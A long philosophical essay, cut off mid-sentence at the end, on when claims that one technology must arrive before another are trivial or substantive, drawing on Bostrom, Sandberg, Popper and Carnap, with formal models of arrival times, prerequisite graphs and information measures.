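# Whether Claims About the Order of Technological Development Say Anything Substantive

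## What a claim about technological order says

Technological order is the sequence in which a civilisation gains the ability to do things, such as smelting iron or splitting the atom. An ordering claim is a claim that one such ability arrives before another, in one history or in a stated range of histories. Historians of technology make such claims when they argue that steam power had to follow simpler machinery. Writers on the long-term future make them when they argue that humanity will be able to destroy itself some time before it can protect itself. If terrible weapons reliably come before defences, every civilisation that keeps inventing passes through a dangerous period. But an ordering claim that is true only because of how its author worded it implies nothing about danger.

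Here are three such claims.

1. Flint axes come before jet planes.
2. The power to destroy a city comes before the power to shield one.
3. Most civilisations can ruin themselves before they can settle other stars.

Most people would accept the first at once, find the second plausible and want an argument for the third. All three have the form "A comes before B", and none can be checked until someone specifies which capabilities A and B are, what counts as arrival, whether "before" allows a tie, and which histories the claim covers.

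### Capabilities and technologies

A capability is something a civilisation can do, however it does it. A technology is a means of doing it, and several technologies may provide the same capability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, takes "technology" very broadly, as all the useful information that people pass on through culture, so that language and double-entry bookkeeping count along with tractors. He speaks separately of basic capabilities, which a civilisation might obtain through one technology or another. The number of alternatives can be large. S. C. Gilfillan, a sociologist of invention, counted 21 basically different means of flying, four ways to make uranium explosive and 20 or 30 ways to control birth, in a 1952 passage that the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) quotes in *Do Machines Make History?*

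An order among technologies can fail where an order among capabilities holds. The inhabitants of a planet without flint might cut first with obsidian, then with bronze, and eventually build jets. The claim that flint axes come before jets would be false of that planet, because it never has flint axes, but the claim that hard cutting tools come before powered flight would still be true.

The second claim does name capabilities, but too loosely. Armies have destroyed cities with fire since antiquity, and walls have shielded cities for about as long. Someone who makes the claim today probably means the power to destroy a city with a single bomb and the power to stop such a bomb, and that is a claim about the twentieth century and after. A civilisation may also obtain a basic capability and never use it, as Bostrom points out in the 2009 essay.

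### What counts as arrival

The arrival time of a capability A, written T(A), is the first moment at which A is available, or infinity if it never is. The definition is hard to apply because "available" could mean available to one government at enormous expense or to anyone at a consumer price.

The arrival of the atomic bomb could be dated to several events. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, as Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the next month. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. By 2018, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and no group other than a state was known to have ever possessed one. This is partly because of treaties and partly because a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which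 are very difficult and expensive to make.

Whether the atomic bomb arrived before the satellite depends on what counts as arrival. The bomb was first demonstrated twelve years before Sputnik launched in 1957. But if a technology arrives only when a private group can do it for itself, the satellite came first, because companies routinely launch satellites and no private group is known to have an atomic bomb.

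Which date matters depends on the threat. The relevant dates for war between great powers are 1945 and 1949, while for terrorism it is the date, still in the future, when a small group can build a nuclear weapon. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) includes this difference in its model by giving large and small organisations different sets of capabilities in a given year. Large organisations tend to get new capabilities sooner because they have more resources, while small ones wait for prices to fall. The paper also argues that groups bent on harm will tend to be small, because most people do not want to hurt others. If that is right, the lag between the two dates provides some protection, and a claim about order that gives only the date of the first demonstration omits that lag.

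People can also easily judge the two technologies in a claim by different standards without noticing. The steam engine came before the revolver if a single specimen is enough, since Hero of Alexandria had a steam-driven device in antiquity and the oldest revolving guns, according to Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*, date from the 16th century. The steam engine also came first if the standard is profitable production, since James Watt and Matthew Boulton were selling engines in the 1770s and Samuel Colt made the mass-produced revolver profitable only in the 19th century. But comparing a German revolver of 1597 with Watt's engine puts the revolver first, because it judges the revolver by its early specimens and the steam engine by profitable production.

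Sometimes an author deliberately uses different standards for when technologies count as having arrived. Bostrom imagines a world of "easy nukes" in which anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. The period of vulnerability begins when someone discovers how to do this, and ends when protection becomes reasonably affordable or technology regresses. The danger therefore counts as having arrived when it is discovered, but the defence only when it is affordable. This is reasonable because one bomb can destroy a city, while one prototype shield protects very little. But it also makes it easier for the danger to come first, so the resulting order is partly due to the choice of standards.

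### Ties and the range of histories

A weakly precedes B if A arrives no later than B, and strictly precedes B if A arrives earlier. Two capabilities seldom arrive at the same instant, but the distinction matters in two situations.

In one case, the same technology provides both the protective capability and the dangerous one. The ability to push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth is nearly the same as the ability to push one onto it. The two capabilities then arrive together, so each precedes the other only weakly, and a claim that the danger comes strictly first is false.

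The other case is where neither capability ever arrives. Both arrival times are then infinite, so weak precedence holds and strict precedence fails. This matters a great deal for the third claim. Suppose that most civilisations die out from drought or disease with nothing more advanced than stone tools, never gaining the power to ruin themselves and never reaching the stars. They all count against the claim on the strict reading and in favour of it on the weak reading, so the weak version could be true of "most civilisations" even if none of them ever passed through a dangerous period.

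The evidence that could refute a claim depends on which histories the claim covers. The first claim is a matter of record if it covers only our own history. Nicholas Longrich, writing on Stone Age inventions, dates chipped stone flakes to some 3 million years ago and hand axes to 2 million, while jet planes belong to the last hundred years. No reasonable change in the meaning of arrival could alter the order across a gap that large. If the claim covers every physically possible history, the record is no longer enough, and the planet without flint refutes it. A claim about most civilisations is even harder to test, because a single case can neither refute it nor do much to support it, and ours is the only technological civilisation anyone has observed.

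Extending a claim from the one history we know to a wider range of possible histories requires an argument, which is often missing. Bostrom notes that someone could accept that technology is very important and still hold that, in a re-run of human history, the Industrial Revolution would have happened at another time and place, or not at all. Whether anything about the order would have stayed the same is a separate question, and we cannot answer it from the actual sequence of events alone.

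### Order, dates and determinism

An ordering claim concerns only which of two technologies arrives first, and gives no dates. Heilbroner believed that the technology of production follows a fixed sequence, but he said in the same essay that this does not let anyone draw up a timetable of future discoveries. We can be sure that whoever first lands people on Mars will already have put a spacecraft into orbit, without knowing the year of the landing. Conversely, good forecasts of dates can leave the order open. If one forecast puts a weapon between 2040 and 2070 and another puts the defence between 2045 and 2080, both may be excellent, but either technology could still come first because the ranges overlap.

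People who want to delay a technology often confuse when it arrives with whether it arrives before or after other technologies. *Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the two with the example of someone who would like a risky advance to come in 50 years instead of 5. That person might want the delay so that some safeguard has more time to arrive first. But if the safeguard is equally likely to come first either way, the delay does not improve the order. A commenter on the post gives an example from biotechnology, where one can hope that good screening of DNA orders will exist before cheap benchtop DNA printers do, without taking a view on whether the printers should come soon or late.

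The order in which technologies arrive can also change while the date of a particular one stays the same. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers the proposal to speed up superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, so that it arrives before other dangerous technologies. The paper argues that slowing those technologies and speeding up beneficial ones could change the order without making superintelligence arrive sooner. The research group Forethought, in *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), thinks too few people study sequence. In its view, knowing which of AI's large effects on the world will come first would guide action at least as well as knowing when advanced AI will come.

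Technological determinism is a different thesis. In *The Dilemma of Technological Determinism*, the historian Merritt Roe Smith (1994) says its central question is how far, and by what means, a society's technology determines its political, social, economic and cultural forms. Karl Marx gave the thesis its best-known wording when he wrote that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner saw that Marx's sentence raises two questions: whether the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill, and whether either mill produces a particular kind of society. He answered yes to the first. On the second, he accepted only a "soft determinism", partly because the Soviet Union of his day had much the same technical base as the capitalist countries but called itself socialist.

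Whether technologies develop in a fixed order is a separate question from whether they shape society. Mills could develop in a fixed order without affecting politics, and inventions could come in any order and still each remake society. Believing that weapons precede defences therefore doesn't commit someone to a view on whether technology shapes society.

### What a claim excludes, and what that is worth

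The word "ruin" in the third claim needs a definition. In the literature on the long-term future, the usual standard is existential risk. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines this as a risk whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Because the curtailment must be permanent, a war that destroyed every large city would not qualify if the survivors' descendants could rebuild. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* sets a lower threshold, "civilizational devastation", which starts at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. A civilisation could well become able to do that much damage long before it could end itself for good, so a claim about ruin may be true on one definition and false on the other.

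Humanity can also run an existential risk without having the capability to destroy itself in the way it fears. Bostrom considers the first atomic detonation, in July 1945, the first man-made existential risk because there was some concern at the time that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but he still counts it as a risk because his definition requires only that people could not rule out the outcome given what they knew. He thinks a much greater risk came later, with the build-up of the American and Soviet arsenals.

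Once we define a claim's terms, we can ask whether it rules anything out. A claim is trivial if its meaning or logical form makes it true in every possible history, and substantive if it is false in at least one. An obvious claim can still be substantive. The claim about flint axes, for example, would be false on a planet without flint.

It is harder to tell whether the claim rules out enough to support a conclusion about risk. Some arguments depend almost entirely on the order. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) holds that a breakthrough to superintelligence brings great risk only if it comes before breakthroughs in biotechnology. If biotechnology comes first, on its account, engineered organisms would already threaten so much that a superintelligent machine could add little to the danger.

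In other arguments, the order is only one part. Bostrom's 2002 paper claims that a self-replicating robot that could destroy the biosphere seems considerably easier to develop than a defence against it, so a period of vulnerability is likely. This rules out a history in which the defence comes first, or at least implies that it is improbable. But he adds that even in such a history, states with nanotechnology might enter an arms race, so the better order would not make the world safe. The worse order would not necessarily make it very dangerous either, because the weapon comes first whether the defence arrives a week later or a century later.

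## When an ordering claim is trivial

One can test whether an ordering claim is trivial by trying to describe a history in which it is false. Bostrom applies this test to his own conjecture that continued research eventually yields every important capability. He says the conjecture "is not tautological" and describes how it could fail, for example if some possible technology remained too difficult to develop no matter how much effort went into it.

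The imagined history only has to be free of contradiction, so it can break the laws of physics. Nobody can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery, but anyone can understand a story in which somebody does, so a claim that is false in that story isn't true by its wording alone. If only physically possible histories counted, a claim that followed from a law of nature would hold in all of them and would look trivial, even though physicists had to discover the law.

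Bostrom gives no general account of how ordering claims become trivial. The division into four ways below is this report's own analysis, as are the repairs, except where they use measurements from a named work.

### Containment

One capability contains another if whoever has the first must also have the second. A civilisation that can send a crew out to Jupiter's orbit can send one out to Mars's orbit, because the ship crosses the orbit of Mars on the way. At every moment when the Jupiter capability is available, the Mars capability is available too, so its first moment cannot be later:

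T(Mars's distance) ≤ T(Jupiter's distance)

The claim that crews will be able to reach Mars's distance no later than Jupiter's is true in every possible history, so it gives us no information about spaceflight. The stricter claim that they will be able to reach Mars's distance earlier is informative, because it would be false if a civilisation stayed at home until it had an engine good enough for Jupiter. Neither claim covers landing on Mars, since a ship that can fly past a planet may be unable to land on it.

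Explosives provide a real example of a tie. The largest bombs dropped from aircraft before August 1945 weighed about ten tonnes. The first atomic test released as much energy as roughly 20,000 tons of TNT. Airborne bombs equal to 1,000 tons of TNT and to 10,000 tons therefore became possible at the same time. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that people could foresee how destructive nuclear weapons would be from the huge difference in energy between chemical and nuclear reactions. The same difference explains why bomb-makers skipped the sizes in between.

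An ordering claim about AI can be trivial because one capability is defined as part of another. Bostrom defines superintelligence as far outdoing people in intellectual work, including technological creativity, so machines that invent better than people must arrive no later than superintelligence. Whether they arrive earlier is an open question.

A well-known argument about the pace of AI depends on that gap. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than how to do the thing itself. He infers that someone will build a slightly worse version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, before anyone builds AGI. If "slightly worse" only means a lower threshold on the same abilities, containment guarantees that the worse version arrives no later.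 But Christiano needs it to arrive earlier, because he expects it to transform the world by itself, with economic growth almost as fast as AGI would bring. His claim would be false if a single insight carried one laboratory past both thresholds, just as the first atomic test refutes the parallel claim about bombs. The claim is therefore substantive, and it depends on his premise that the slightly worse version is easier to work out.

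If an ordering claim is trivial because the later capability includes the earlier one, it can be fixed by claiming a gap between them, preferably of a stated length. For example, "Crews will be able to reach Mars's distance at least ten years before Jupiter's" is substantive because it is false in many possible histories.

### Circular measures

The claim that easier technologies come first is trivial if the speaker judges a technology's difficulty by how late it arrived, because later technologies are then harder by definition. The claim is substantive only if the speaker measures difficulty by something other than the date, such as money, energy or the number of parts.

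*Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery* (2009) uses size to measure how easy things are to discover. The first minor planet that astronomers found, Ceres, was so large that they initially took it for a planet. Between 1802 and 2008 the average diameter of newly discovered minor planets fell by about 2.5 per cent a year, and an exponential curve accounts for 93 per cent of the variation. Newly discovered mammals became smaller at almost the same rate between 1760 and 2003, but there the curve accounts for only 31 per cent. For chemical elements, the paper counts light ones as easy. By that measure, ease fell more slowly, by about 0.7 per cent a year, and the curve accounts for 35 per cent of the variation. All of these results could have been different. Helium, for instance, is the second-lightest element, but chemists didn't isolate it on Earth until 1895.

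Stone tools provide a test closer to technology. Archaeologists long presumed that making blades was a great leap in ability. Muller, Shipton and Clarkson (2022), in *Stone toolmaking difficulty and the evolution of hominin technological skills*, measured the difficulty by experiment. They filmed one expert toolmaker who had practised four techniques for a similar amount of time each. The techniques produce discoids, which are cores worked around the edge; handaxes, which are tools shaped on both faces; Levallois flakes, which have a planned shape and are detached from a core prepared with many small strikes; and prismatic blades, which are long, narrow flakes.

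The team took a longer pause before a strike as a sign of difficulty. They also measured the platform, the small area of a flake that receives the blow, because a smaller platform requires a more precise strike. Finally, they weighed each flake against all the flakes from the same core, since a smaller share means a more intricate sequence of removals. These are the medians that Muller and colleagues found:

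| Technique | Time per strike (seconds) | Platform area (mm²) | Flake's share of total flake mass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discoids | 0.60 | 160 | 0.67 |
| Handaxes | 0.60 | 38 | 0.39 |
| Levallois | 0.53 | 80 | 0.24 |
| Prismatic blades | 0.77 | 39 | 0.36 |

The traditional sequence is handaxes, then Levallois, then prismatic blades. "Easier first" fails somewhere in it on each of these measures. Levallois was easier than the earlier handaxes by strike time or platform area, and harder than the later blades by intricacy. The order of Levallois and blades is less secure, because archaeologists now know of systematic blade-making from long before our species existed. One modern toolmaker is also weak evidence about early humans. Still, the claim was able to fail these tests only because someone had measured difficulty without looking at the dates.

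An ordering claim can become circular again through the choice of measure. *Complexity and technological evolution* (Vaesen and Houkes 2017) lists nine definitions of technological complexity, including the number of different parts in a tool, the number of tools in a toolkit, how hard a skill is to learn, and the length of the shortest description of an object. These definitions often rank technologies differently. An automatic gearbox has more parts than a manual one but is simpler to use. Antler spear points have as many parts as stone ones and were probably easier to make. A researcher who tried all nine definitions and reported only the one that rose over time would be choosing the measure to fit the dates.

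Total spending on research has a similar flaw. Spending accumulates for as long as people keep trying, so a technology that arrives late tends to have a large total whether or not it was hard to develop. The cost of repeating the invention from a fixed starting point is a better measure, but it is much harder to obtain.

Even with a good measure of ease, easier technologies sometimes arrive after harder ones, so ease is at best one influence on the order. Charles Babbage conceived his mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991, decades after the first electronic computers. Sandberg notes that workshops in Babbage's time could probably have made the parts precisely enough. He also mentions "sleeping beauties", technologies that people know about long before anyone puts in the money or effort to develop them.

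### Unspecific quantifiers

The claim "some capabilities precede others" is true of almost any history. It holds whenever two capabilities arrive at different times, or when one arrives and another never does, since never arriving counts as arriving later than any date. It is false only if no capability ever arrives or all of them arrive at once, and no one would want to argue about such histories.

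Bostrom comes close to making a trivial ordering claim in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. He adds that the urn is presumably "highly tubular", because certain technologies must emerge before others can be reached. This claim has some content, because it would be false if inventors could reach any technology from any starting point. But it doesn't specify which technologies must come first, so it is compatible with weapons being reachable before defences and with the reverse.

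Small changes in wording can greatly change how much a claim rules out. Researchers on cultural evolution often treat it as an established fact that human technology grows more complex, but Vaesen and Houkes find at least five versions of this claim in the literature. The weakest holds only that cultural evolution has produced complex technologies. Another holds that some technologies are too complex for any one person to have invented alone. The other three say that complexity rises overall despite local declines, that it rises in every generation, or that it rises in a regular numerical pattern, such as an exponential. One smartphone is enough to establish the weakest version, but it doesn't show that complexity rises in every generation, which a single generation with simpler tools would refute. A writer can easily prove the weak version and then go on as if the strong one were established.

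A writer can repair an unspecific claim by naming the capabilities it covers, or by stating what share of them it covers and how to draw the sample. "Most weapons arrived before a defence against them" can be tested against a list of weapons, as long as the list wasn't chosen to fit the claim. Vaesen and Houkes recall that the biologist Daniel McShea found in 1991 that researchers arguing for rising complexity in living things had often picked examples that supported their case. They expect the problem to be worse for technology, because biologists can sample from each large branch of the tree of life, while there is no agreed tree of technologies.

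A claim that sets no time limit is also loosely quantified. "Some day a weapon will arrive long before any defence against it" is substantive, because it is false in a history where a defence quickly follows every weapon. But unless the claim includes a deadline, no evidence up to any given date can refute it, because such a weapon might still arrive later.

### Elastic terms

Encryption may be a counterexample to the claim that weapons come before defences. A powerful quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use. Sandberg says the US National Security Agency, Google and others are racing to put resistant encryption in place before such machines exist. If they succeed, the defence will have come before the weapon.

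Someone who wanted to keep the claim could reply that the defence hasn't arrived until every bank and ministry has installed it, that a quantum computer isn't a weapon, or that the weapon here is codebreaking, which is centuries old. Each reply is arguable, but if a person is free to use whichever one suits the case, the claim doesn't rule out any possible history.

This kind of triviality is hard to see in advance, because the wording may look precise until someone produces a counterexample. The fault may also lie in an ordinary word, such as "sufficiently" in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it "sufficiently" leaves its present state of weak policing and weak global governance. If a reader took survival as proof that civilisation had sufficiently left that state, nothing could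 refute the hypothesis.

The obvious solution is to fix the definitions beforehand and say what would count against the claim. Bostrom does this for "devastation" by giving it a numerical threshold. People may have good reasons to revise a definition after a counterexample, but they then have to apply the new definition to every case, including those that used to support the claim. For instance, dating defences by general use normally means dating weapons that way too, which might put some weapons later than the defences against them.

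### Jet planes and flint axes

Bostrom illustrates his tubular urn by remarking that we are unlikely to find a society that uses both jet planes and flint axes. Hardly anyone would disagree, but only because the remark is obvious.

Bostrom's remark is not trivial, because we can describe a society that uses both stone axes and jets without contradicting ourselves. For example, a country's religion could forbid felling trees with metal while its national airline flies jets. Highland New Guinea comes close to being a real case. Some communities there were still making and using stone axes in the second half of the twentieth century, when jets were already flying over the island. Whether they count against the remark depends on whether the axe-makers and the airline passengers belonged to one society, and "society" can be defined broadly or narrowly.

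The remark is plausible because of facts about materials and knowledge. A jet engine needs metals that stay strong at high temperatures. People who can refine and machine those metals can also make steel axes, which are less brittle than flint ones and easy to resharpen. And in a society with an aircraft industry, ordinary metalworking is unlikely to stay secret from woodcutters. If flint were tougher than steel, the woodcutters might well have kept using flint.

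The remark is also about which technologies people use, not when they first appeared. People gave up flint axes because they had something better, but they kept the ability to make them. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for breaks among dated African sites of the Oldowan, an early tradition of simple stone tools. They found no gap long enough to suggest that people had ever forgotten how to make stone tools. People can still make handaxes today, as the expert whom Muller and colleagues filmed did, but only jets are in everyday use.

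The remark therefore gives less support to an ordering claim than it first appears to. Even if no society ever uses both flint axes and jets, the axes need not come first. A society might build jets without ever having had flint, or take up flint axes only after a collapse had put an end to its jets. The order follows only if we add that toolmakers need a hard cutting edge before they can work metal, and that stone is the most likely source of one. These additions are reasonable, but they too depend on facts about the world. Bostrom hedges the point with "presumably" and "not likely".

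Some claims that seem obvious lack support. Vaesen and Houkes conclude that the available evidence neither establishes nor undermines the claim that technological complexity grows, though they grant that the idea has great intuitive appeal.

Conversely, a trivial claim may be far from obvious. Suppose that a certain bomb arrives before the shield against it, and that a certain virus arrives before the vaccine against it. Then either the bomb arrives before the vaccine or the virus arrives before the shield. Few people would see at a glance that this holds in every possible history, but the proof is short. If the bomb does not arrive before the vaccine, the vaccine arrives no later than the bomb, which gives:

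T(virus) < T(vaccine) ≤ T(bomb) < T(shield)

So the virus arrives before the shield. The argument uses no facts about weapons or medicine.

### Whether a prerequisite is part of what a technology is

Sandberg comes close to a general principle of technological order in his chapter. He observes that some technologies depend on others and cannot be developed without them. Telescopes, he notes, need clear glass, telegraphs need electricity, and computers need switching components. People can sometimes see such a dependency long in advance. In 1714 Emanuel Swedenborg noted that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need a motor with enough force for its weight.

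Sandberg writes that many technologies that do not depend on each other develop slowly and separately, which makes their order "highly contingent", and he proposes no general rule for them. For instance, he sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and he thinks the opposite order would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. He does not say whether the principle about dependence is trivial.

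The general claim that no technology arrives before its prerequisites is trivial, because it follows from the meaning of "prerequisite". Any content must come from particular dependencies, such as the telegraph's dependence on electricity. A sceptic might reply that these are trivial too, because a prerequisite is part of what the technology is. On this view, nobody would call a device a telegraph if it didn't run on electricity.

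The sceptic's reply works for the electric telegraph, which uses electricity by definition, but not for the capability it provides, which is sending a message across a country faster than a rider can carry it. In the 1790s the French did this with towers, movable wooden arms and telescopes. The claim that telegraphs need electricity is therefore trivial if it describes the technology and false if it describes the capability.

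The atomic bomb is a harder test, because both routes to it lead to the same kind of weapon. The Hiroshima bomb used highly enriched uranium, while the bomb tested in July 1945 and the one dropped on Nagasaki used plutonium. Enriched uranium therefore can't be part of the definition of an atomic bomb, since two of the first three didn't use it. Neither material is a prerequisite, because a prerequisite is needed on every route.

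The sceptic's fallback claim, that an atomic bomb needs one material or the other, is much closer to the truth but still isn't true by definition. Szilard knew in 1933 what he meant by a nuclear explosion, before the investigations that, as Bostrom recounts, showed what it would take to cause one. If it had taken only glass, metal and a battery, the result would still have been a nuclear explosion.

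The sceptic has a stronger case with computers. Sandberg notes that a computer needs switching components but that, in principle, they can be relays, vacuum tubes or transistors. The term "switching component" describes what the parts do, not what they are made of, so it covers every route. It also comes close to defining a computer, which is a machine that works by switching between states. The claim that computers need switching components is therefore nearly trivial, while the claim that they need transistors is substantive but false. In general, a prerequisite described broadly enough to cover every conceivable route tends to become part of the technology's definition. A substantive prerequisite usually names a material or a process, which someone may find a way to do without.

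### Trivial claims that help and substantive claims that don't

A trivial claim can be used to show that a set of forecasts is inconsistent, even though it can't be used to predict what will happen. If one capability contains another, the contained capability must be at least as likely to have arrived by any given date. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance that a crew will be able to reach Jupiter's distance by 2080, but only a 20 per cent chance for Mars's distance. Even someone who knows nothing about rockets can tell that at least one of those numbers is wrong.

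The rule about bombs and vaccines can do the same for forecasts by separate groups. A panel on weapons might predict that the bomb comes before the shield, and a panel on disease that the virus comes before the vaccine. A third group, working on budgets, might assume that the vaccine will be ready before the bomb and the shield before the virus. Each prediction is reasonable alone, but the four can't all be true. Someone who dismissed the rule because it is true by logic would lose an easy way to catch the mistake.

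Substantive claims can also be useless. Bostrom points out that ruling out even one scenario gives us some predictability, but that is a very low bar. The claim "No civilisation builds a jet before it can work metal" rules out a great many imaginable histories, and perhaps carries a lot of information when measured in bits, but no government decision depends on it.

A claim's usefulness depends on which histories it excludes. Suppose a government deciding whether to fund research on a shield against a new weapon learns that the shield cannot arrive before radar. This is informative about civilisations in general, but the government already has radar, so it still doesn't know whether the shield could be ready before the weapon. A narrower claim, that the shield needs a sensor nobody can build within twenty years, could answer that question if the weapon is ten years away.

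## How technological order is formalised

A formal model makes it possible to count the histories that an ordering claim excludes, or to weight them by probability if some are more likely than others. The simplest model contains only arrival times. Adding prerequisites, alternative routes and chance makes the model more realistic, but each requires a further assumption about how technology develops.

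### Arrival times and lost capabilities

The argument about Mars and Jupiter applies to any capability B that contains another capability A. The moments at which A is available include every moment at which B is, and perhaps others, so the earliest moment for A cannot be later than the earliest for B:

T(A) ≤ T(B)

The inequality also holds if B never arrives, because no date is later than infinity.

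When neither capability contains the other, the inequality implies only that A was available at some point by the time B arrived. A might have disappeared in between. Astronauts first landed on the Moon in 1969, decades before anyone sold a smartphone, but nobody could have repeated the landing in the year smartphones arrived. This matters when A is meant to protect against B, because a vaccine that came before an engineered virus is no help if the only factory able to make it closed ten years before the virus appeared.

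This problem disappears if we assume that capabilities are never lost. A is then available from T(A) onwards, so a list of arrival times describes the whole history. The rest of the models make this assumption, which is reasonable for knowledge that many people share but poor for skills that a single organisation holds.

### Prerequisite graphs

Most technologies have some prerequisites but no fixed position relative to everything else. A partial order can represent this with a "before" relation in which nothing comes before itself, and A comes before C if A comes before B and B before C. Unlike an ordinary ranking, it can leave pairs unranked. We can draw it as a graph with an arrow from each prerequisite to whatever needs it. The arrows cannot form a loop, because a technology in the loop would have to come before itself.

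Take four capabilities: working metal (a), drawing wire (b), making batteries (c) and sending messages by electric telegraph (d). Suppose that wire and batteries both require metalworking, and that the telegraph requires both wire and batteries. If no two capabilities arrive together, four of them can arrive in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 sequences. Metalworking has to come first and the telegraph last, so only two sequences remain:

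- metalworking, wire, batteries, telegraph
- metalworking, batteries, wire, telegraph

The graph allows either one, although in our own history wire came thousands of years before batteries.

A graph of this kind also sets a limit on dates. The telegraph can't arrive until the later of its two prerequisites has:

T(telegraph) ≥ max[T(wire), T(batteries)]

There is no limit in the other direction. A civilisation with wire and batteries may take decades to build a telegraph, or never bother.

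The model assumes that every arrow holds in every history the claim covers, and that a capability needs all of its prerequisites. Whether graphs drawn for real technologies match the historical record is a separate empirical question.

### How much a claim rules out

The telegraph graph excludes 22 of 24 sequences, which sounds like a lot. Philosophers have proposed two ways of saying how much.

The earlier one, from Karl Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), doesn't use numbers. Popper held that a statement is more informative about the world the more it rules out. He defined its empirical content as the class of its potential falsifiers, the possible observation reports that would contradict it. A tautology has no potential falsifiers. One statement has more content than another if it rules out everything the other does and something else as well, which can happen because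 it is more universal or more precise. "Every weapon arrives at least ten years before a defence against it" has more content than the same claim about nuclear weapons only, and more than the claim that every weapon arrives before its defence by some unspecified margin. But the content of the two weaker claims can't be compared, since each rules out a history that the other allows.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, gave every statement a number instead. They started from its logical probability, which is the probability it has before any evidence comes in. If that probability is p, the amount of information in the statement is:

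−log₂(p)

The unit of information is now usually called a bit, and one bit corresponds to ruling out half the possibilities. The running example is a census of three people, each male or female and young or old, which gives 64 possible results. The statement that the first person is a young man and the second a young woman leaves four results possible. If all 64 are equally likely, the statement has a probability of 1/16 and carries four bits.

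Sequences of inventions can take the place of census results. If all 24 sequences are equally likely beforehand, the telegraph graph has a probability of 2/24 = 1/12 and carries log₂(12) ≈ 3.58 bits. A containment claim is true in every possible history, so it has a probability of 1 and carries 0 bits.

The amount of information a claim adds also depends on what the audience already believes. Carnap and Bar-Hillel proved that the information a statement adds to existing knowledge is −log₂ of its probability given that knowledge. If someone is already 99 per cent sure that metalworking comes before jets, the claim adds about 0.014 bits, while its denial would add about 6.6 bits. A substantive claim can therefore be almost as uninformative as a trivial one, and this is true of many ordering claims that everyone accepts.

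The information in separate claims doesn't simply add up. Each of the four arrows in the telegraph graph carries one bit if it is the only one we learn, but together they carry 3.58. Suppose we learn them one at a time:

| Arrow | Sequences left | Bits added |
|---|---|---|
| Metalworking before wire | 12 | 1.00 |
| Metalworking before batteries | 8 | 0.58 |
| Wire before telegraph | 3 | 1.42 |
| Batteries before telegraph | 2 | 0.58 |

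The second arrow adds less than one bit because the first has already made it likely that metalworking comes early. The third adds more than one bit because, combined with the first, it also implies that metalworking precedes the telegraph. Carnap and Bar-Hillel give a more extreme example: two statements each narrow 64 possibilities to 32 but have only one possibility in common. Each statement carries one bit alone, but together they carry six. The information in separate claims adds up exactly only when the claims are independent, as claims about two unconnected pairs of technologies would be if all sequences were equally likely.

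#### What the number depends on

Popper thought that any scale for comparing all statements must contain an arbitrary element that logic does not supply. In the telegraph example, one such element is the choice to leave ties out of the count of 24. If capabilities may also arrive together, there are 75 possible arrangements of four, and the graph allows three of them, since wire and batteries can now tie. With all 75 equally likely, the same graph carries log₂(25) bits, about 4.64, although the facts about telegraphs are the same.

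A worse consequence of treating all sequences as equally likely is that we could learn nothing about future weapons from past ones. Suppose that three weapons have each arrived before a defence against them. If all sequences of the four weapons and their four defences were equally likely at the start, the chance that the fourth weapon also precedes its defence is still one half, because the order within one pair is independent of the order within another. Carnap and Bar-Hillel noticed that giving equal weight to every complete description of the world likewise prevents us from learning about the future from experience. They required a probability measure for ordinary science to treat one instance of a property as evidence for the next. Anyone who thinks past weapons are evidence about future ones must therefore reject equal weights, and with them the exact figure of 3.58 bits.

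A claim can carry 0 bits without being trivial. If arrival times are measured on a continuous scale, the chance that two unrelated capabilities arrive at exactly the same time is normally zero. The claim that they don't tie then has a probability of 1 and carries 0 bits, but it could still be false. Carnap and Bar-Hillel, who worked with a finite language, warned that in an infinite one some factual statements would carry no information by their measures.

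Contradictions are at the other end of the scale. A graph with a loop allows no sequences, so it has a probability of zero and carries infinite information. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result and remarked that a contradiction is "too informative to be true". Their measure counts how much a statement excludes, whether or not the statement is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes an alternative by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who counts only true statements as information. But a false statement can be more useful than a true one. In the entry's example, a caterer who will have exactly 200 guests is better off hearing "201" than "between 100 and 200". Similarly, if a weapon precedes its defence by ten years, a forecast of eleven years is better than a forecast of one to fifty.

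The two approaches give different results for purely existential claims. Popper would assign zero empirical content to "somebody will one day build a shield against this bomb", because no single observation report could contradict it. Measured by probability, the same claim may carry several bits if a shield looks unlikely. Someone deciding whether to rely on the shield might reasonably care both that the claim is bold and that it has no deadline after which it would count as false.

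### Alternative routes

A telegraph can draw its current from a hand-cranked magneto (a small generator) instead of a battery, so the telegraph graph should not show a battery as a requirement. When a capability can be reached by more than one route, an arrow to it from a step on only one route does not hold in every history.

We can represent a route as a set of steps that together are enough to reach B. A must precede B only if A lies on every route, so the prerequisites of B are the steps that all of its routes have in common. The limit on dates changes too. On each route, the last step to arrive causes the delay, and B has to wait only for the route that is ready soonest:

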